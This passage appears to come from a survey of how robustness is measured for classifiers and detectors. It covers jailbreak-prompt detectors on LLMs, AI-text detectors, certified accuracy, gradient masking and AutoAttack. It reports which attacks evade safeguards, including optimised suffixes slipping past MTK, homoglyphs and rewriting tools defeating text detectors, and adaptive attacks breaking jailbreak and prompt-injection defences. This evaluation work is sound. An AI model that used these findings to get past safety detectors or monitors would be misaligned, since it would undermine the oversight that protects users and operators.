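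The attacker submitted published jailbreak prompts without access to the detector and without optimising against it, so the attacks were not adaptive. An adaptive attacker could also use these prompts, so the detection rate under the best adaptive attack would be no higher than in these results and possibly much lower.

The researchers first set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On real-user prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, MTK's FPR at those thresholds was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. With only 200 prompts, chance could raise the FPR from the 5% target to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model were above that. Setting MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the sample size.

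The Dolly threshold made MTK's detection rate look better by allowing more false alarms. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks with that threshold, but its false positive rate on ToxicChat was 23.6%. With the threshold set on ToxicChat instead, the false positive rate fell to 5.4% and the average detection rate fell to 57.0%.

Results vary widely between the families in that average. The next table lists AUC, then MTK's TPR at the nominal 5% FPR, for four of the twelve families. SAA wraps a request in a template and adds an optimised suffix, Zulu translates the request into Zulu, AutoDAN evolves a jailbreak template, and DrAttack splits the request into parts.

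| Model | SAA | Zulu | AutoDAN | DrAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.942 / 0.114 | 0.902 / 0.034 | 0.969 / 0.936 | 0.922 / 0.584 |
| Llama-3 | 0.918 / 0.002 | 0.975 / 0.752 | 0.984 / 0.956 | 0.960 / 0.862 |
| Mistral | 0.981 / 1.000 | 0.958 / 0.688 | 0.925 / 0.108 | 0.928 / 0.124 |
| Vicuna | 0.850 / 0.026 | 0.866 / 0.108 | 0.961 / 0.744 | 0.957 / 0.788 |

On Llama-2, SAA has an AUC of 0.942 but a TPR of only 0.114 at an FPR of 0.054. If the scores of both classes followed normal distributions with equal variance, that AUC would imply a TPR of about 0.73 at the same FPR. The actual TPR is lower because nearly 89% of the SAA prompts score in a narrow band just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the FPR to 0.076 captures the whole band, and the TPR jumps to 1.000. The prompts in this band still score higher than at least 92.4% of the benign prompts, which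 keeps the AUC high.

The released SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so the low TPR might have been a quirk of that request. The researchers therefore built 850 new prompts with different requests and tested them with and without the suffix. This gives a direct comparison of what one alteration does to each measure:

| Model | AUC without suffix | AUC with suffix | TPR without suffix | TPR with suffix |
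|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.935 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3 | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.969 | 0.007 |
| Mistral | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Vicuna | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.067 | 0.018 |

On Llama-2, adding the suffix costs four hundredths of AUC and 82 points of detection. On Mistral it makes almost no difference.

At a 1% FPR, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average over the twelve families. The ranges here are over the four chat models:

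| Detector | Mean AUC | Mean TPR at 5% FPR | Mean TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 0.554–0.742 | 0.125–0.369 |
| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 0.350–0.697 | 0.178–0.220 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 0.085–0.529 | 0.008–0.268 |
| Linear probe | 0.881–0.950 | 0.403–0.705 | 0.188–0.416 |
| Perplexity | 0.521–0.595 | 0.121–0.252 | 0.085–0.171 |

On Llama-2, the perplexity baseline has a mean AUC of only 0.574, compared with 0.935 for MTK, but it detects more attacks at a target false positive rate of 1% (17.1% against 12.5%). The baseline detects every SAA prompt because the suffixes look like gibberish, while MTK detects none. Choosing detectors by AUC would therefore rule out the perplexity baseline, even as a supplement to MTK.

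Some low detection rates come from a poor ranking instead. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 has an AUC of 0.090 on SAA, so no reasonable threshold would make it a good detector. AUC is still useful for distinguishing these cases from other low detection rates, and *Beyond AUROC* recommends roughly this use.

The detection rates also depend on which stored examples MTK uses, a detail that few papers would report. When the researchers kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the examples, MTK's TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0 to 1. On Llama-3, replacing 200 of the malicious examples with SAA-like ones raised the TPR for SAA from 0.002 to 1.000 and lowered the average for the other eleven families from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, the same change lowered that average from 0.472 to 0.095 and did not improve detection of SAA.

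The study counts every detected attack prompt, whether or not it would have worked, so a high TPR here does not mean that much harm was prevented. The researchers checked 40 responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

### Detectors of generated text

A false alarm from a detector of AI-written text can mean accusing a student of cheating. Researchers in this area widely use a fixed false positive rate, but they set it in different ways.

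*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of more than six million texts, unrelated to the image benchmark of the same name. Its generators run from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same texts. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) tests seven detectors on datasets new to all of them. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a working paper from the University of Chicago, compares three commercial detectors and an open one under "policy caps", its term for limits on the FPR that an institution might set.

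| Study | Human texts that set the threshold | One threshold for each | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dugan, Hwang and colleagues | the benchmark's human texts | detector | 5% |
| Dugan, Zhu and colleagues | 200 per domain | detector and domain | 5% |
| Tufts and colleagues | 500 per task | read off the ROC curve | 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | detector and cap | 0.01% to 10% |

All four choose the threshold on the same human texts that they use to measure the FPR, so the FPR matches the target more or less by construction, and the results don't show whether it would on new text. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) instead set thresholds for the detector Binoculars on one set of peer reviews from the ICLR conference and applied them to other ICLR reviews. Thresholds set for FPRs of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% gave 0.8%, 1.5% and 2.2%. On reviews from another conference, NeurIPS,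 the same thresholds gave 0.3%, 0.6% and 0.9%. In both cases, the FPR exceeded the strictest target by the largest factor.

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues assume an attacker who has one attempt and knows nothing about the detector, and who makes simple changes such as swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets (homoglyphs). They call their measure accuracy, but it covers only machine-written text, so it is a TPR:

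| Detector | No attack | Homoglyphs | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 9.3% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 37.7% | 43.5% | 80.3% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 59.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 66.2% | 61.0% | 64.0% |

Homoglyphs exactly reverse the order of these four detectors. Synonym swaps and paraphrasing leave Originality first and raise its TPR. The researchers suspect that a detector does better when an alteration happens to make the text more like its training data. The TPR of a detector trained on GPT-2 text also rose after synonym swaps, from 56.7% to 79.4%.

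The competition allowed teams to train on the benchmark's texts and use the code for all eleven attacks. The two best teams each caught 97.7% of texts at a 5% FPR with the attacks included. This shows how well a detector can do against attacks known in advance, but Dugan, Zhu and colleagues caution that it provides little evidence about performance on unseen generators or new attacks. Homoglyphs were the hardest attack, with an average TPR of 49.2% across all systems, even though teams had the attack code.

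An average can hide which detector is better against a particular attack, as two baselines without such preparation show. Over all eleven attacks, Binoculars averages 71.3% and RADAR 69.6%. RADAR does better against homoglyphs, by 59.3% to 37.7%, while Binoculars does better against paraphrasing, by 80.3% to 67.3%. A school's choice between them should depend on which attacks its students use.

Tufts and colleagues found that the gap between detectors depends on the FPR at which they are compared. Over the whole dataset, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.849, and LogRank, an older method based on how predictable each word is, had an AUC of 0.776. At a 10% FPR, Binoculars caught 72% of the generated text and LogRank caught 50%. At a 1% FPR, Binoculars caught 58% and LogRank caught 9%. On one task, a detector with an AUC of 0.89 caught less than 20% of the generated text at a 1% FPR. Across all their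 tests, AUC tracked the TPR most closely at false positive rates of 40% to 60%, which are too high for any school or publisher to accept.

The researchers tested attacks that an ordinary person might try. Asking the language model to sound as human as possible had little effect and sometimes made its text easier to detect. Asking it to rewrite a person's draft lowered the TPR of the detectors that had done well and raised that of some that had done badly, which narrowed the gap between detectors. The researchers also point out that it is debatable whether a detector should flag a human draft that a model has polished.

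Jabarian and Imas's results show how much the detection rate can depend on the cap on false positives. At a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of AI text, depending on the generator. At a cap of 0.5%, it missed all AI text. Its scores were nearly all at one extreme or the other, and about 0.7% of human passages got the top score along with the AI text, so GPTZero could meet the stricter cap only by flagging nothing. In a set of 1,992 passages, 0.7% is about 14 and the stricter cap allows nine, so roughly five human passages caused the difference between the two results.

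Dugan, Hwang and colleagues ran into similar floors. ZeroGPT could not get below an FPR of 16.9%, Fast-DetectGPT below 0.88% or Originality below 0.62%.

Jabarian and Imas also put the AI text through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors. GPTZero missed 26% to 77% of the rewritten text, depending on the genre and generator. Originality missed 2% to 21%, and Pangram, the best of the commercial detectors, missed at most 5%. Jabarian and Imas report these rates separately from the policy caps, so the figures don't show how much rewritten text each detector would catch at a common FPR.

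### Arbitrary limits, cliffs and small samples

One objection to reporting TPR at a fixed FPR is that the choice of FPR is as arbitrary as the threshold it replaces. This choice can change which method ranks higher. On Llama-3, MTK has a higher TPR than the linear probe at 5% FPR (74.2% vs. 68.3%) but a lower one at 1% FPR (17.4% vs. 41.6%).

An operator can often calculate its FPR limit from its workload instead of choosing a round number. If a million benign prompts arrive and staff can review 100 false alarms each day, the FPR must be at most 0.01%. A public benchmark isn't designed for a particular operator, so its limit will always be partly a convention. Still, an FPR of 1% is closer than 50% to what most operators could tolerate, and AUC gives the two equal weight.

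A harder problem is that detection can rise sharply just above the chosen FPR. In MTK's results for SAA on Llama-2, raising the FPR from 0.054 to 0.076 raises detection from 11% to 100%. With 500 benign prompts, that is an increase of 11 false alarms, from 27 to 38. *Beyond AUROC* distinguishes this case from SAA on Llama-3, where a small change in the threshold would not help. In a table that gives only the TPR at 5% FPR, both cases look like the same failure.

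A cliff is a bigger problem when the benign sample is small. With 27 false alarms on 500 benign prompts, the 95% interval for the true FPR is roughly 4% to 8%. That is wider than the cliff, so a different sample of benign prompts could easily have put the threshold on the other side of it.

The relative error of an FPR estimate grows as the rate falls. Tufts and colleagues have 500 human texts per task, so their 1% FPR means five false alarms, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%. If one input in 1,000 is malicious and the TPR is 90%, the share of alarms that are false ranges from 77% to 96% over that interval. The competition's threshold for each domain allows ten false alarms in 200 texts, which gives an interval of about 2.4% to 9.0%.

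An estimate of a 1% FPR to within 0.2 points either way takes about 9,500 benign inputs:

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 9,500

The same relative precision at a false positive rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000 benign examples. *On Reliability of Efficient Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) raises the same problem for membership inference, where getting more observations means training more models. A detector of malicious prompts usually just needs more benign prompts, which take little compute to score, so using only 500 is harder to justify.

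There is also a minimum below which a target has no meaning. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, set the threshold of an adversarial image detector at the k-th lowest of n benign scores and flag anything above it, with

k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

For n = 500 and α = 1%, k is 496, so four of the 500 scores lie above the threshold. A new benign input from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the 501 positions among the old scores, and five of those are above the threshold. Its chance of causing a false alarm is 5/501, just under 1%. This is an average over the samples the defender might have drawn, and the false positive rate (FPR) at any one threshold can differ substantially from it. For α = 0.01%, the defender needs at least 9,999 benign scores. With fewer, k is larger than n, and no observed score is high enough to serve as the threshold. Jabarian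 and Imas used 1,992 passages with a strictest cap of 0.01%. Three of their four detectors had one false alarm at that cap, which is already an FPR of 0.05%.

Later work on membership inference suggests that low-FPR results can be unreliable for individual inputs. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) re-examined the attack proposed by Carlini, Chien and colleagues. Earlier tests had set the threshold on labelled data from the target model, which an attacker would not have, and had assumed that half of the records were members. When the researchers took the threshold from stand-in models and assumed that at most 10% were members, precision often fell far below its earlier near-perfect level. At extremely low false positive rates, the attack also flagged very different records when they repeated the training.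 The full ranking was more stable, which gives some support to measures like AUC.

### Several points, with intervals

One reply to these objections is to report TPR at several false positive rates, with intervals, separately for each type of attack. This deals well with cliffs, since TPRs at 5% and 8% FPR would have exposed the one for SAA on Llama-2, and caps of 0.5% and 1% do expose GPTZero's. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) does part of this by plotting each detector's TPR against the share of the text replaced, separately for FPRs of 1% and 5%. Reporting several rates also makes the choice of FPR less important, because readers can look at the one nearest their own limit.

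The intervals have to include the uncertainty in the threshold. If a researcher keeps the threshold fixed and resamples only the attacks, the interval for SAA on Llama-2 is narrow and misses the main risk, which is that a different benign sample would move the threshold. Resampling the benign prompts as well, and resetting the threshold each time, would sometimes move it past the point where the detection rate changes sharply, so the interval would cover most of the range from 11% to 100%. An interval that wide doesn't help someone who wants a single figure, but it is correct for a threshold so close to that point.

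Splitting results by attack type also makes some estimates less precise, because some types have few examples. One type in *Beyond AUROC* has only 19 prompts. MTK caught 14 of them on Llama-2, and the 95% interval for that TPR runs from 49% to 91%.

An attacker will choose the family with the lowest TPR, which is a reason to report the minimum, but the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If a detector's true TPR were 60% on each of twelve families, and each family had 40 prompts, the lowest measured TPR would average about 47%. Using more prompts per family largely removes this problem. MTK's lowest TPR on Llama-2 is 3.4%, measured on 500 Zulu prompts, which is too far below its average of 57.0% to be explained by sampling error.

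## How the strength of the attack limits every measure

A test counts only the adversarial examples that the attack finds. If a weak attack misses some, the classifier looks more robust than it is, whichever measure the researcher reports. A larger test set makes a detection rate more precise but does not correct this error.

Take again the ten-input detector, with its threshold of 0.5 and its positives at 0.35, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Suppose the budget lets an attacker lower any positive's score by up to 0.50, but the researcher's attack manages only 0.25:

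| Measure | Researcher's attack | Best possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, of positives first caught | 1/4 = 25% | 4/4 = 100% |
| TPR | 3/5 | 0/5 |
| Accuracy | 8/10 | 5/10 |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |

A measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case ASR, and a measured TPR, accuracy or AUC is an upper bound on the worst-case value. These bounds hold for the inputs, threshold and budget tested, and only if every counted success is real. A counted success may be false if the judge made an error or the attack changed the input's true label.

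A high attack success rate (ASR) is more informative than a low one. An ASR of 90% shows that the classifier is weak at that attack budget, whereas an ASR of 5% could mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack is poor.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy bounds the worst case from the other side. It is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right and for which a verifier, a program that analyses the network mathematically, proves that no change within the budget can make it wrong. So

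certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ measured post-attack accuracy

For each input, the verifier calculates a lower bound on the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score under any perturbation within the budget. If the bound is above zero, no attack within the budget can succeed. If it isn't, the verifier can split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one, which is more precise but can take exponentially long. An input that the verifier can't resolve in time counts as uncertified, even if no attack could break it.

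Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared pairs of networks with the same architecture. They trained the first, the teacher, on attacked images. The second, the student, learned from the teacher with a loss that also makes a network easier to verify. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the results were:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
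|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's worst-case accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so no future attack can lower the measured figure by more than 0.85 points. The teacher's worst-case accuracy could be from about 0% to 41.99%. Its certified accuracy of about 0% mostly reflects the limits of the verifier, which failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

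These ranges don't show which network is more robust, but the ranges for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, do. With a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, the student's certified accuracy was 93.98%, above the teacher's 93.83% accuracy under attack. So the student is better in the worst case on those images, whatever attacks people invent later.

Measured and certified accuracy can also rank training methods differently. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than a rival method (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). Each method's worst-case accuracy lies between its certified and measured accuracy, and the two ranges overlap, so either method could have the higher worst-case accuracy.

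Guarantees on AUC work the same way and can be loose or tight. Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD₈₀ and tested it on telling photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Its clean AUC was 0.908, and its worst-case AUC was somewhere between 0.434 and 0.768. For the detector they proposed, the two bounds were never more than 0.014 apart. The detection rate at a 5% false positive rate is closer to what a defender needs, but none of the methods they tested in 2021 gave a useful guarantee on it.

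### Why attacks fail

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, so they fail when the gradient gives no useful direction. Suppose a detector rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before computing the score. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress. A slightly larger change moves some pixels to the next level and can change the score considerably. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. An attacker can get around the rounding by leaving it out when computing the gradient and then testing the resulting image on the real detector.

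Masking can also happen by accident. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar image can make every unit in a layer output zero, which makes the gradient exactly zero. They designed attacks for this situation but warn that some of their measured AUCs may still be too high.

Meinke and colleagues dealt with the same problem by starting one of their attacks from seven versions of each image: one with reduced contrast, three with random changes across the whole budget and three with very faint noise. They also ran a black-box attack with 5,000 queries per image. They tested four released models whose designers had reported nearly perfect AUCs under attack at 8/255. At a limit of 0.01, about a third of that, three of the four lost nearly all their robustness. The AUC of one fell from 0.996 to 0.086 on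 house numbers after the attack. The fourth model kept an AUC of at least 0.805 on each of the four main test sets.

An attack works by increasing a loss function, and a poor choice of loss function can have the same effect as masking. Suppose the true class's score is 20 higher than the other class's. The true class then has a probability of 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. Cross-entropy computed from that rounded probability is zero, and so is its gradient. An attack that directly reduces the difference between the two scores avoids this problem.

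AutoAttack includes a loss that divides the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change the loss. A two-class detector has no third score, so this part of AutoAttack cannot run on it. "Tested with AutoAttack" may therefore mean a weaker set of attacks for a detector than for a ten-class classifier.

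An attack can also miss a change that would fool the classifier because it takes too few steps, in the extreme case only one. A classifier trained on one-step attacks may learn to resist only those, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one classifier trained this way with a budget of 12/255 had an accuracy of 80.23% on clean inputs and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

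More steps don't always make an attack strong enough. The same paper reports that another classifier kept 51.31% accuracy after 50 steps of projected gradient descent, a standard attack, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. The paper attributes the difference to AutoAttack's use of several complementary attacks.

Attacks that don't use gradients are a useful second test, but they can be weaker than gradient attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested a face-recognition network with a privacy defence called MID. Under Square, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, this network kept 88.8% accuracy, while an undefended network kept 0.2%. Each of AutoAttack's two main gradient attacks cut the MID network's accuracy to 0.9%, and all four attacks together cut it to zero. Testing with Square alone would have made MID look like an excellent defence against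 adversarial images.

### Attacks designed for the defence

An attack can work well on ordinary classifiers and still fail on a defence it was not designed for. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how often this has misled people. Ten detection methods were broken in 2017. Researchers then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks got around all seven, one of them only partly. A later study broke all 13 defences that it tested from 2018 to 2020. Several designers in that period had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, so an adaptive attack is not necessarily a strong one.

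Recent evaluations of language models show the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tests defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported ASR of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but 96% in the same setting against a search that adapts to the defence. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a jailbreak guard with an ASR near zero against a fixed attack fails in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapts.

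*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested about ten defences on each of two AI agents that use web pages. The table gives the share of attacks that compromised the agent, for the defences where adapting the attack made the most difference:

| Defence and agent | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, first agent | 15.9% | 80.6% |
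| SnapGuard, second agent | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| ICD, second agent | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, second agent | 60.9% | 88.3% |

In every other case, adapting the attack raised its success rate by at most 7.3 percentage points. The largest increases came where the fixed attack had done worst, so the lowest success rates were the least reliable. Adapting the attack also reversed the ranking of SnapGuard and DeAction on the first agent. The fixed attack succeeded 15.9% of the time against SnapGuard and 70.4% against DeAction, while the adaptive attack succeeded 80.6% of the time against SnapGuard and 74.1% against DeAction.

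No single attack works well against every defence. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) uses AutoAttack for classifiers trained on attacked images. For its own defence, it reports accuracy under a gradient attack that averages over random draws, because that attack lowered accuracy the most. This makes the comparison less uniform but fairer, since each defence is tested with an attack that works well against it.

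### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make weak tests less common. Two of its four attacks follow the gradients of different losses and adjust their own step size, so the researcher has fewer settings to get wrong. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square, makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists defences with their accuracy under AutoAttack and under the strongest attack known for each. In April 2026, the best classifier for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a post-attack accuracy of 73.71%. An ordinary classifier on the same list had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a post-attack accuracy of 0%. The 73.71% is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might lower it. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the highest certified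 accuracy at this budget is 40.39%, for a network with a specialised architecture and a clean accuracy of 54.84%.

Several entries show how AutoAttack can miss a weakness. In three cases, researchers took a robust classifier from the leaderboard and added a component to it:

| Added component | Original classifier | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
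| MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another classifier | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack alone, each addition seemed to improve robustness, and the first would have topped the leaderboard. Stronger attacks removed the entire gain in all three cases. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack computed gradients through a smoother approximation of the added component. For the neural ODE block, it also used adversarial images made against the original classifier. These images fooled the modified network on many inputs where the white-box attacks had failed, which strongly suggests that the network's gradients were misleading.

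The modified classifiers all ended up scoring below the originals, but this does not prove that the additions made them worse. The attacks on the originals may have been less well suited to them, so the originals' figures could also be too high.

According to RobustBench's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, defences on the leaderboard should not be random or run an optimisation loop, because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks from outside, partly to stop designers from tuning their defences to AutoAttack.

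### The same attack in different libraries

Researchers usually take attacks from software libraries, and implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, with every computation of an output or a gradient counted as a query. Limiting queries matters because some attacks use several per step, so the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation.

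They score each attack by its optimality, which measures how close it comes to the best combined attack. For every image, the combined attack uses the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. Let A be the area under the accuracy-budget curve for the attack in question and A* the area for the combined attack, both up to the budget at which the combined attack brings accuracy to zero. Let B be the area if accuracy never fell. Then

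optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

If the clean accuracy is 0.9 and the curve runs from 0 to 10 units of budget, B is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the combined attack has an area of 4, an attack with an area of 5 has an optimality of (9 − 5)/(9 − 4) = 80%. An attack's overall score is its average optimality across the networks.

When the budget capped the sum of the absolute pixel changes, APGD, one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with its designers' code but only 26% in the ART library. These scores reflect how small the changes were, not how often the attack succeeded. With no limit on the size of the change, the designers' version succeeded on 100% of images and the ART version on 98.8%, but the ART version made much larger changes than necessary.

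The main cause was that ART's version, by default, started the search from five random points instead of one, so it used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. With unlimited queries, the extra starts might have made the attack stronger.

The designers' own code can also have this problem. On ImageNet, under two other kinds of budget, APGD scored 36.2% and 39.1% with the original code, but 95.9% and 97% with the AdvLib library, which uses a different loss by default.

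These differences can undermine published comparisons. If two papers report accuracy "under APGD" for equally robust defences, but one uses a weaker implementation of the attack, that paper's defence will look better. A new attack can also seem like a major advance if a paper compares it with a poorly configured older one. Papers should therefore report the library, its version, the loss, the number of restarts and the query limit along with the attack's name. A fair comparison also needs the same attack code for both defences, unless one of them requires an adaptive attack.

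The optimality score is also limited because the combined attack only takes the best results from the attacks tested. If all of them fail on a network for the same reason, such as masked gradients, one could score 100% on it and still be far from the true worst case. AttackBench includes only gradient attacks, which makes a shared failure more likely. No attack had an overall score of 100%, so combining attacks still finds smaller changes than any single attack.

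### Low transfer rates

Some researchers test a detector only with a transfer attack, because they lack access to its internals or expect real attackers to lack it. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, from September 2026, shows how misleading the result can be. The study trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. It used each detector to build attacks on 2,000 manipulated images, with a budget of 8/255, and tested those attacks on all the other detectors.

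One attack was a version of AutoAttack without the loss that needs three classes. The other, CW-EOT, pushes the score past the threshold by a set margin and averages over small rotations, shifts and noise. The table gives the mean ASR over all targets, counting only images that the target had classified correctly before the attack:

| Where the attack images come from | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
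|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 99.78% | 99.96% | – |
| One other detector, on average | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best dissimilar detector for each image | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Best of all 59 other detectors for each image | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

"Dissimilar" excludes detectors that share the target's architecture or were trained on all of the target's manipulated images. The last two rows apply to an attacker who can try many versions of an image, up to 118 in the last row, and learn which one works.

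A researcher who built the attack on one randomly chosen substitute detector would, on average, report an ASR of 7% or 20% for targets that fail almost every time in the white-box setting. Much of the difference depends on how similar the chosen substitute is to the target. With other factors held equal, sharing an architecture raised AutoAttack's transfer rate by 22 percentage points, and sharing the same kind of pretraining raised CW-EOT's by 21.

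A transfer test can therefore show that a classifier is weak, but not that it is robust. Each successful transfer is an image within the budget that fools the target. A failed transfer shows only that one image did not work, and an attacker with a better substitute may find another that does. The RAID image benchmark found the same large gap between substitutes. A low transfer rate can still help estimate the risk from attackers who have similar substitutes and no way to check their results.

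The exact percentages may not hold for better detectors. Many of the 60 were mediocre even on unaltered images, with a mean AUC of 0.753 on a mixed test set. The study also trained each combination only once, so it didn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

### When a low success rate is credible

Several checks can expose a weak attack before anyone mistakes its failure for robustness:

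| Check | What to expect if the attack works | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the size of the change | Success on every input | Some inputs still resist |
| Add steps and restarts | The ASR levels off | The ASR keeps rising |
| Try random noise of the same size | The attack succeeds much more often than the noise | The noise does about as well |
| Attack an undefended classifier | ASR close to 100% at ordinary budgets | Low ASR there too |
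| Add black-box and transfer attacks | They find little that the white-box attack missed | They break many more inputs |
| Adapt the attack to the defence | The ASR changes little | The ASR rises sharply |

Removing the limit on the change is a simple way to catch broken code. In AttackBench, one attack in the Foolbox library succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images without a limit. A rate that low suggests a problem with the attack or too few queries. Without a limit, a one-sided attack on a detector should reduce the TPR to zero.

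One of the weaker defences on RobustBench had an accuracy of 18.50% under standard AutoAttack, but this fell to 7.40% when researchers ran the Square attack 30 times from different starting points. In a separate adaptive test, a different network with the same defence had an accuracy of 0.16%.

The noise control helps only if the noise has the same budget as the attack. The optimised changes in Eddoubi and colleagues' image attacks reduced AUC several times as much as noise of comparable size, so the attacks clearly passed this control. If noise makes the classifier misclassify an input on which the attack failed, the attack's search missed a solution within the budget.

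In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the classifiers kept about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's two gradient attacks, and AutoAttack's other two attacks caused no further errors. This is reassuring because it is what one would expect if the gradients were not misleading, but a stronger attack could still lower the accuracy.

The adaptive attack is the hardest check to judge because it has no standard procedure. It should target every part of the defence, including the detector's threshold, but the designers of the defence have little incentive to try as hard as an outsider would. Releasing the model and code can help outsiders find what the designers missed, as happened with the three modified classifiers on RobustBench.
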